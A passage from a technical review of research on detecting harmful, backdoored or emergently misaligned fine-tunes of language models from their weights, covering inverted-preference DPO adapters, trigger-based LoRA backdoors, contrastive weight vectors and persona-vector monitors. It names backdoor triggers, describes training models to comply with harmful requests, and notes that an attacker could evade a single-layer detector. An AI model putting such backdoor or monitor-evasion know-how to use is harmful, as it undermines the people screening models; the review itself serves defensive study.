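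One of the six was a LoRA model that complied with 73% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was not. When its largest directions of change were read as words, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. Refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The words therefore showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether the model had learned to drop its refusals when the trigger appeared or to keep them. To find that out, an auditor would still have had to test the model or use a classifier trained on adapters with known behaviour.

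## Telling from an adapter's weights what it was trained to do

Building a classifier that recognises what an adapter learned requires adapters whose training the researcher controls. Paul made 38 of them for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify from the weights alone what kind of training had produced each one. Paul pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before making the adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on the main tests, but it is less clear what it had learned to recognise.

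### Making and measuring the adapters

Many of the adapters came from DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$. Human raters chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. For any answer $y$, let

$$s(y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the current model and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability before training, so $s(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

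$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in this study) and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one.

Paul inverted the preferences by swapping the two answers in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters compared some answers for harmlessness and others for helpfulness. Swapping the answers trains a model to prefer the more harmful answer in the harmlessness pairs and the less helpful one in the helpfulness pairs.

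| Group | Method | Adapters | What varies within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 10 | random seed |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO | 8 | 50 to 2,000 training steps |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO | 6 | 50 to 2,000 training steps |
| Refusal steering | calculated from activations | 6 | strength |
| Sycophancy steering | calculated from activations | 4 | kept for a later test |
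| Left over from a pilot | DPO | 4 | mixed, not used in the main analyses |

Paul made the steering adapters without any training, by measuring how the model's activations differed between contrasting examples, such as refusing and complying, and writing that difference directly into the LoRA matrices at a chosen strength.

All the adapters have rank 8 and change the query and value matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. The query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. For each of the 56 weight differences, Paul computed the usual measures of size and shape, such as Frobenius norm, stable rank and entropy. Paul added the direction features after a pilot study with six DPO adapters, in which measures of size did worse than chance at telling the two kinds of inverted training apart (AUC 0.275).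 These features are cosine similarities between the adapter's largest left singular vectors and those of a "healthy centroid", an average of the healthy adapters in the training set.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Paul fitted it on about 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest.

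### Perfect scores on very small tests

The classifier separated healthy from drifted adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also separated all six pairs of the healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups with an AUC of 1.00. Within each drifted group, its scores ranked the adapters almost exactly by training length or steering strength, with rank correlations between 0.956 and 1.000.

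With several hundred features and only 23 adapters in the larger training set, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, so only the test adapters provide evidence. The comparison of healthy with drifted adapters had 11 test adapters, and the most interesting comparison, inverted harmlessness against inverted helpfulness, had only five. If those five were three of one kind and two of the other, as a proportional split would give, random scores would give a perfect AUC one time in ten.

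The same arithmetic applies to what Paul calls module specialization. On this comparison, the query matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.50 and the value matrices alone gave 0.83. Paul concludes that query weights show that something changed, while value weights show what kind of change it was. But three adapters and two adapters form only six pairs, so the classifier ordered three pairs correctly using the query matrices and five using the value matrices, a difference of two pairs. The confidence intervals, 0 to 1 for the query matrices and 0.25 to 1 for the value matrices, rule out almost nothing.

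A stronger result came from principal component analysis, which doesn't use the labels and so can't overfit to them. Paul flattened each DPO adapter's weight differences into a vector of about 352 million numbers. The first principal component explained 20.6% of the variance and perfectly separated inverted harmlessness from inverted helpfulness. Paul had expected the first component to reflect training length, but training length was more closely related to the second (rank correlation 0.589).

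Paul also reports that the first component had no correlation with training length (−0.056) and concludes that the two are independent, but this doesn't follow from one overall correlation. If longer training pushed the harmlessness adapters further right along the component and the helpfulness adapters further left, the two trends could cancel out, leaving an overall correlation near zero despite a strong effect within each group.

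### Drift, or just DPO?

Every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning, and every drifted one came from DPO or steering. There was no DPO adapter trained on the original preferences, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise supervised fine-tuning would have got the same perfect score. The results fit this explanation. The classifier gave the inverted-helpfulness adapters drift probabilities near 0.999, just like the inverted-harmlessness ones, although they were hardly more harmful than the healthy adapters. (They may have become less helpful, which Paul's behavioural test did not measure.)

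The missing control is especially important because of how DPO begins. Before training, $s(y)$ is zero for both answers, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient. Because $B$ also starts at zero, the first update changes only $B$. If a run on inverted preferences has the weight difference $\Delta W$ after that update, a run on the original preferences with the same seed has $-\Delta W$. These two matrices have the same size and shape and, apart from an arbitrary sign, the same left singular vectors. After one step, none of the features could reliably distinguish an adapter trained to avoid harm from one trained to prefer it. The two weight differences will stop being exact negatives of each other as training continues, but only an experiment with benign DPO adapters could show how quickly, and whether the classifier would detect the difference.

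The DPO adapters are also far from independent. They all have the same random seed, and those in the same group learned from the same 200 examples. Each step covers eight examples, so a run of 2,000 steps goes through the full set about 80 times. The adapters in a group are therefore close to snapshots of a single training run, and a random split puts adapters very similar to the test adapters into the training set. For each kind of inverted training, the study has closer to one independent adapter than to six or eight.

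The seed matters because it determines the random starting values of $A$. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarisation. The $A$ matrices were similar when the runs shared a seed, but had little similarity when the seeds differed, even for the same task. The $B$ matrices depended less on the seed. In Paul's study, the healthy adapters have various seeds and the DPO adapters have only one, so a classifier has another way to tell them apart that is unrelated to values.

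The classifier and the principal component could have separated the two kinds of DPO adapter because of differences in their training examples, though not because of a shared seed. Harmlessness pairs contain many requests for harmful things, and helpfulness pairs contain many ordinary requests, so the weights may reflect the subject matter of the prompts as well as which answer the model learned to prefer. Even two sets of 200 examples from the same part of the dataset might produce separate clusters. Testing this would require several runs for each objective, with different seeds and examples, and a test set made up entirely of runs on examples that weren't used in any of the classifier's training runs.

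Researchers who screen adapters for image generators have faced this problem too. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect adapters specialised for illegal sexual images without producing any. They distinguish traces of the training recipe, such as rank and learning rate, from peculiarities of one dataset and from the content itself. Their controlled study used legal adult material. They trained 1,000 adapters of each class with varied recipes, and tested on datasets left out of the training. For some image models, a classifier using the raw weights beat their own method, which feeds random noise through the adapted model and records its activations. But they found that the classifier did better because it recognised datasets. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) also randomises the learning rate, rank and optimizer,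 so that a classifier can't succeed by learning a fixed recipe. Paul instead held the DPO recipe constant, which makes the comparison between the two DPO groups cleaner but provides no evidence about adapters that someone else trained differently.

### From weights to harmful behaviour

Paul then gave the adapted models HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used a small safety classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the replies. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of the instructions on average and the healthy ones with 11.2%. This difference of 15.4 percentage points exceeded the ten that Paul had set as the threshold for a meaningful increase. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the difference was 11.3 points. Harmful compliance rose with the number of training steps up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. The inverted-helpfulness adapters complied with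 15.3% of the instructions, an increase too small to meet the threshold.

The rank correlation between the classifier's drift probability and harmful compliance was 0.72 over 24 adapters, ten healthy and 14 from DPO. This sounds like a way to estimate how harmful an adapter is, but Paul notes that it mostly reflects the boundary between the two groups. A simple calculation shows how much of it the boundary could account for. Suppose that all 14 DPO adapters ranked above all ten healthy ones on both measures, and that the order within each group was random. The average rank correlation would then be

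$$\rho = \frac{10\,(5.5 - 12.5)^2 + 14\,(17.5 - 12.5)^2}{24\,(24^2 - 1)/12} = \frac{840}{1150} \approx 0.73$$

where 5.5 and 17.5 are the average ranks in the two groups and 12.5 is the average of all 24. So a correlation of 0.72 is about what one would expect if the drift probability carried no information about severity beyond which group an adapter belonged to.

Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Frobenius norm of the change ranked the adapters by harmful compliance almost perfectly (about 0.99). But the norm and compliance both grew as training went on, as many other quantities would. An adapter trained with a higher learning rate could have a larger norm without being more harmful. In a pilot, Paul found that after 600 steps, when the behaviour had diverged the most, the overall norm and rank measures were still within 4% of the healthy average. Size might help someone who already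 knows what kind of training an adapter had, as Paul suggests, but it is a poor way to find harmful adapters without that knowledge.

When Paul trained the classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and applied it to the steered ones, the AUC was 0.00. Paul takes this to mean that steering changes the weights in the opposite way from DPO, so a monitor calibrated on DPO would pass steered adapters as safe. The AUC does not show that they would pass, because by Paul's description it means only that every steered adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter. The DPO scores were near 0.999, so a steered adapter could have scored 0.9 and still looked unhealthy. The steered adapters were also broken, and at every strength tested the models repeated tokens instead of producing coherent text. Llama Guard marked 99.4% of this output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found none of 300 replies harmful. The experiment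 is a warning that a classifier can fail on a type of adapter it was not trained on, but it gives very little evidence of how a working steered adapter would score.

Some of the findings hold despite these objections. Training on inverted harmlessness preferences did make the model more harmful, and this result doesn't depend on the classifier. It also seems safe to conclude that two DPO runs with the same settings but different data change the weights in distinguishable ways, and that the size of the changes alone doesn't distinguish them. But there is no evidence yet that the classifier can separate harmful DPO from harmless DPO, which a monitor would need to do.

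### A classifier for backdoored adapters

A larger study looked for backdoors instead of changed preferences. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed only 20 numbers per adapter. They took the weight differences of four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21 and described each with five statistics:

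- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of them all;
- the singular-value entropy;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

For each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, they fitted a separate logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each regression correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 of each kind. The clean adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, code and other subjects. For the backdoored adapters, 1% to 5% of the training examples contained a trigger, either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". These shares are much closer to a realistic attack than the 20% to 50% in the previous section's backdoored models.

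None of the 20 numbers is a direction, although direction features had by far the largest coefficients in Paul's classifier. The numbers probably work because training one fixed trigger to produce one fixed response concentrates the weight change in fewer singular directions and lowers its entropy. Used alone, the two measures of size were the weakest features for every model, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The best single feature was kurtosis for Llama (average AUC 0.979) and entropy for Gemma (0.823). A broad disposition such as flattery has no fixed trigger and need not concentrate the weight change this way, so this success doesn't carry over to values.

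The test is also easier than screening a public library would be. The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. For one model, the classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a library with 100,000 clean adapters would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms. The classifier also uses only layer 21, so someone who knew this could put a backdoor in other layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not try to evade the detector, and suggest that a determined attacker might do so by spreading the change over more directions.

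### Many pairs of matrices, one weight change

Both studies computed their features from the product $\Delta W = BA$ and not from the matrices $B$ and $A$ that an adapter file contains. This matters because many different pairs give the same product. A small example with rank 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 12 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

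For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, the product $(BG)(G^{-1}A)$ equals $BA$. At rank 8 or 16, $G$ can mix all the columns of $B$ and all the rows of $A$, so two adapter files can look completely different but change the model in exactly the same way. A classifier that takes $B$ and $A$ as input would have to learn to ignore these differences, which takes a lot of data.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before any learning takes place, by using the SVD of $\Delta W$ instead of the two factors. Computing that SVD directly is slow, because $\Delta W$ is a large matrix. But it has rank at most $r$, so there is a shortcut:

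1. Use a QR decomposition to write $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^{\top} = Q_A R_A$. The columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are perpendicular and have length one, while $R_B$ and $R_A$ are only $r \times r$.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get $M = R_B R_A^{\top}$, so that $\Delta W = Q_B M Q_A^{\top}$.
3. Take the SVD of $M$. Its singular values are those of $\Delta W$, and multiplying its singular vectors by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ gives the singular vectors of $\Delta W$.

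In their test, this took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix instead of 73. A fixed rule for the order and signs then gives each weight change one standard form, unless some of its singular values are equal. W2T feeds the resulting directions and singular values into a transformer, which learns to predict properties of the adapter.

The standard form greatly improved W2T's predictions. In one test, networks read adapters that teach an image generator to draw faces and predicted attributes of the faces in the training data. W2T's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 50 out of 100, while three networks that read the raw matrices scored between 6 and 16. When Han and colleagues removed the standard form from W2T, its scores fell almost to the level of those three networks. GLNet, an earlier network whose design accounts for the same ambiguity, scored 49, which suggests that handling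 the ambiguity matters much more than which method is used to handle it.

Results on language models were mixed. For adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, W2T predicted each adapter's accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99. Those adapters differed in their training settings, so W2T may partly have learned which settings work well. The task most like detecting a disposition was predicting which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text. W2T did better on this task than any other method tested, but still poorly, with a score of 5.7 out of 100 and an AUC of 0.61.

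Another ambiguity remains when an adapter changes several matrices that work together. In standard attention, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and the same is true of the value and output matrices (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026, *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*). A change in one matrix of a pair can therefore cancel a change in the other, so a method that describes each of the four matrices separately can register a change that has no effect on behaviour. Paul's adapters avoid this problem because they leave the key and output matrices unchanged.

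### Why a detector may not transfer between training methods

Paul recommends calibrating a separate detector for each training method. The steering experiment is weak support for this, but *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides better evidence. In it, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and tracked the singular values during training. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and scores each one. At every learning rate they tried, GRPO concentrated the weight change in fewer directions as training went on. Supervised fine-tuning also concentrated the change at very low or very high learning rates, but at moderate rates it spread the change over more directions after about 25 steps.

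To find the cause, they moved from one method to the other in stages. They first replaced the human-written solutions with the model's own correct answers, and the weight change was still spread out. Then they subtracted the average score for each problem from the score of each answer to it. If one answer in four is correct, for example, the scores change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. This step alone made the weight change concentrate, as in full reinforcement learning, even though the versions with and without it used the same set of sampled answers. One term in the training rule can therefore raise or lower effective rank, even when the subject and goal stay the same.

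Liu and colleagues did not test DPO, but it also learns from the contrast between answers to the same prompt, so it may well concentrate the weight change in a similar way. If so, entropy and effective rank would help distinguish Paul's healthy adapters from any DPO adapter, including one trained to be safer. Paul's learning rate for DPO, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, is at the lower end of the range where Liu and colleagues found that the two methods diverge.

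LoRA and full fine-tuning also leave different traces. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the SVDs of the complete weight matrices before and after training, not the SVD of the difference between them. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold. Among the top ten singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning almost none. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but the model fine-tuned on mathematics had none at rank 2,048. Their number also depended on the learning rate and on LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$.

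Intruder dimensions affect behaviour as well. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of these dimensions, the models recovered much of their ability to predict general text and lost little accuracy on the new task. A detector trained on adapters could easily rely on such dimensions, and it would then have almost no signal to use in a fully fine-tuned model.

Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning appears to leave many weights unchanged, but mostly because small updates are lost to rounding. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that most of the previously unchanged weights did change when they raised the learning rate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that weights that looked unchanged in bf16 had often changed in a more precise format. The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. For the same released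 model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues report 54%, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report 77% using a different threshold.

The more useful difference is where the weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely alters a weight matrix's largest singular values and directions, while supervised fine-tuning shifts both considerably. They saw the same small shifts in two public models trained on preferences, one with DPO. Five reinforcement learning runs from one base model also tended to change the same weights, although the training data differed. The overlap was about 0.58 in one layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled a layer's internal coordinates, the overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance, so where the weights change seems to depend more on the base model than on the training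 data.

But two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, including two trained on mathematics, and found that the cosine similarity between their weight changes was close to zero in nearly every layer. A detector that compares each new model with a reference direction, as Paul's does with the healthy centroid, might therefore get little useful signal from reinforcement learning, even when the new model learned the same subject as the reference models.

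Sorting models by training method before applying a detector may not be enough either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of weights that change depends more on how closely the training data match what the model would already write than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Training on inverted preferences pushes a safety-trained model towards answers it would rarely give, so the resulting DPO adapter may look quite different from an ordinary one. A detector calibrated on ordinary DPO adapters might flag it only because the answers were unfamiliar, and could miss a harmful adapter trained on answers the model was already likely to produce.

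## Comparing a weight change with a direction for misalignment

The classifiers in the previous section learned from dozens or hundreds of adapters whose training was known. Another approach needs only two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained to behave badly and one trained to behave well. The difference between their weights gives a direction for misalignment, and an auditor can check whether a new weight change points the same way. The main test case so far is emergent misalignment, where the model's behavior after training is hard to predict from the training data.

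### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code containing a vulnerability. After this training the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

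The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In the usual scoring, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least about 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish.

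Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither made the model malicious. The educational control is more informative because the model learns to write almost the same vulnerable code, but the request gives it an innocent reason. The code alone therefore cannot explain why the first model became malicious. Telling the two insecure-code models apart is a hard test for anyone inspecting weights, because they were fine-tuned on nearly identical text but only one fine-tune changed the model's dispositions.

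Later work found both stronger and weaker versions of the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned in both training runs. Smaller models are more susceptible to bad advice than to insecure code. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one run of Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 29% of the time after training on subtly wrong professional advice, while a run on insecure code did so only 4% of the time. Most of the small-model experiments below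 therefore use bad advice.

### A direction from two opposite fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, construct their direction as follows:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt that requests evil answers, and again under one that requests the opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. Call the resulting weights $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$.
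3. Subtract: $w = \theta^+ - \theta^-$. This is the contrastive weight vector.
4. For a new fine-tune of the same base model $\theta_0$, compute the weight difference $\tau = \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_0$ and score it by its cosine similarity with $w$.

Earlier work on task arithmetic used a single fine-tune minus the base model. Subtracting the second fine-tune instead cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the answers. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moves them by $(5, 1)$ in the evil copy and $(5, -1)$ in the good copy. The first weight changes because of the format and the second because of the values. The contrastive vector is their difference, $w = (0, 2)$. A harmless fine-tune that teaches only the format moves the weights by $(5, 0)$. Its cosine with the evil copy's weight change is 0.98, which would cause a false alarm, but its cosine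 with $w$ is 0.

In this example, the evil copy's own weight difference has a cosine of only 0.20 with $w$, because the copy mostly learned the format. A large change in values can therefore produce a low cosine, and there is no natural threshold for an alarm. For scale, Altaf reports a cosine of 0.08 between two runs that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Wikipedia text with only 1% of their examples in common.

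Fierro and Roger added contrastive vectors to models' weights to test whether the vectors affect behaviour. They compared this method, weight steering, with activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. On questions unlike the training examples, weight steering was better at changing the content of sycophantic answers, whereas activation steering often changed little beyond the tone. Weight steering also generalised better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions.

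In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge scored how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. For each method, the paper reports the strongest setting that kept the text coherent.

| Change to the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Activation steering | 14.1 | 8.6 |
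| Contrastive weight vector | 90.7 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary task vector | 95.6 | 74.5 |

Both the contrastive vector and the ordinary task vector clearly have a causal effect on the behaviour. Activation steering was weak in some cases, but it made Qwen about as sycophantic as the contrastive vector did (90.5 against 91.0).

For monitoring, Fierro and Roger computed the cosine between $w$ and the weight differences of models trained either on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment or on control datasets. They made one version of $w$ from the personality questions described above and another from the emergent-misalignment datasets. Apart from a few cases they call weird, the cosine distinguished models trained on the two kinds of dataset. The personality version is more impressive because its training answers were about personality, yet it flagged models trained on narrow datasets in other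 domains.

### What the score may be picking up

Fierro and Roger tested whether the cosine identifies a model's training dataset, which is not quite the same as identifying misalignment. For example, the "evil numbers" dataset consists of number sequences with sinister associations, and its makers meant it to cause emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on it and found that it did not do so. A monitor that gave those models low scores would be right, but grading it by dataset would count four errors. A proper test would compare the cosine with a measured rate of misaligned answers.

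The contrastive vector also contains every difference between the two sets of answers, including accidental ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent resistance disappeared when the lengths were matched. If the evil answers used to produce $w$ were shorter than the good ones, $w$ would partly be a direction for brevity, and a harmless fine-tune on short answers would score as slightly evil.

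Perin and colleagues' results suggest that such extra content can be substantial. They made a contrastive vector for hallucination, the confident invention of facts. Adding it to Llama lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 77.1% to 36.1%, and in the experiment where they subtracted it, the score fell to 0.3%. The vector for evil reduced the score only to 74.5%. It may therefore contain little extra content, but the method used to make it does not guarantee this.

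Some evidence suggests that harmful and useful weight updates have a lot in common. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight updates from useful, harmful and safety training. The strongest overlap was between useful and harmful updates or, in models with safety tuning, between useful and safety updates. The paper found no separate region of the weights for safety. These results support subtracting one fine-tune from another, because a single harmful update would probably resemble many harmless ones. They don't rule out a useful contrastive direction, since overlap between subspaces ignores signs, and harmful and safe training could move the weights in opposite ways along the same directions.

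The models trained for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) would allow a stricter test. Its benchmark covers eight open models and thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of the datasets have a benign control with the same prompts but different answers, and each pair uses the same random seed and training settings. The benchmark measures behaviour, but a good weight monitor should be able to distinguish the two models in each pair, and it could not do so by recognising the subject or the training recipe.

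### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Fierro and Roger used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning did. A plausible reason is that an adapter has far fewer trainable parameters in which to store changes unrelated to the trait. Such changes make $\tau$ and $w$ longer without making their directions more similar, which pushes the cosine towards zero.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also teach a model different things from the same data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B became broadly misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, but not after full fine-tuning on the same code. The cosine between the change in the model's activations and a misalignment direction was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. No adapter rank tested gave a negative cosine. A monitor that gave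 the fully fine-tuned model a low score would have been correct. Some of LoRA's apparent advantage could therefore come from cases where full fine-tuning on "bad" data does not produce a bad model.

LoRA has a weakness of its own, which follows from its random starting matrix. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A_0^{\top} A_0$$

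up to a constant, where $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would follow and $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$. Multiplying by $A_0^{\top} A_0$ discards everything except $r$ of the $k$ input directions. If two runs start from the same $A_0$, they keep the same directions and their changes are easy to compare. If they start from different ones, they keep different directions, and the expected cosine shrinks by a factor of about $r/k$. For a rank-16 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is 1/256. Training also changes $A$, which may restore some of the agreement, but experiments in the previous section found that $A$ matrices from different seeds stayed dissimilar even for the same task.

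A developer who monitors their own training runs can use the same seed for all of them. Someone screening a stranger's adapter cannot choose its seed, so they would need reference runs with several seeds to learn what cosines to expect.

### Persona vectors

The better-known way to detect such shifts uses activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Perin and colleagues describe the calculation: have the model answer questions under prompts that induce a trait and under prompts that suppress it, use a judge to discard answers that do not fit, and average the activations at one layer over each set. The persona vector is the difference,

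$$s = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

To monitor a fine-tune, one runs the original and fine-tuned models on some prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along $s$. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. Another advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the procedure can start from a plain-language description of the trait.

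Wang and colleagues reached a similar result without choosing the trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. One of the strongest, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In some cases it was active before their behavioural test detected any misalignment.

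Nghiem and colleagues tested activation monitors on new datasets. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights with LoRA, saved checkpoints during training, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others. Across all four models, this gave 468 test checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. Their own monitor projects activations onto seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy.

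| Monitor | AUC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change, per layer | 0.937 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, total | 0.760 | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The persona vector flagged nearly every dangerous checkpoint, but also a quarter of the safe ones. These figures are less precise than a sample of 468 checkpoints would suggest, because the checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the persona vector's false positive rate is 12% to 42%.

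Surprisingly, the size of the weight change in each layer did about as well as the persona vector by AUC, although it contains no information about direction. All the runs used the same adapter rank, number of examples and number of epochs, so size would probably do worse on adapters from many different trainers. Nghiem and colleagues did not include a contrastive weight vector among their baselines, so it is unknown whether Fierro and Roger's cosine would beat the per-layer sizes of the weight change, let alone the seven traits.

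They found that in Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the seven trait scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice. Only the distance moved distinguished the two runs. A cosine ignores distance, so used alone it would have rated the harmless and harmful runs alike in these two models. This result comes from a space of seven activation directions and may not carry over to billions of weights. But it would take no extra work to report the distance moved along $w$, which is $\lVert \tau \rVert \cos(\tau, w)$, next to the cosine.

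The seven-trait monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its main benefit was that it took less compute than repeatedly generating and judging answers. A weight monitor would take even less at each checkpoint, because it needs no prompts. The seven-trait monitor failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and $\tau$ also leaves out any problems the model had before fine-tuning.

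### The slope at the start of training

Instead of training two reference models, one could try to calculate which weight changes make the model more misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf collected 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data, one misaligned answer $a^+$ and one aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length, and defined the margin

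$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) = \text{average of } \ln p_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \ln p_\theta(a^- \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question. The margin rises when misaligned answers become more likely relative to aligned ones. Unlike a judge's verdict, it changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient $\nabla\mathcal{M}$, which is the direction in which a tiny change to the original weights would raise the margin fastest.

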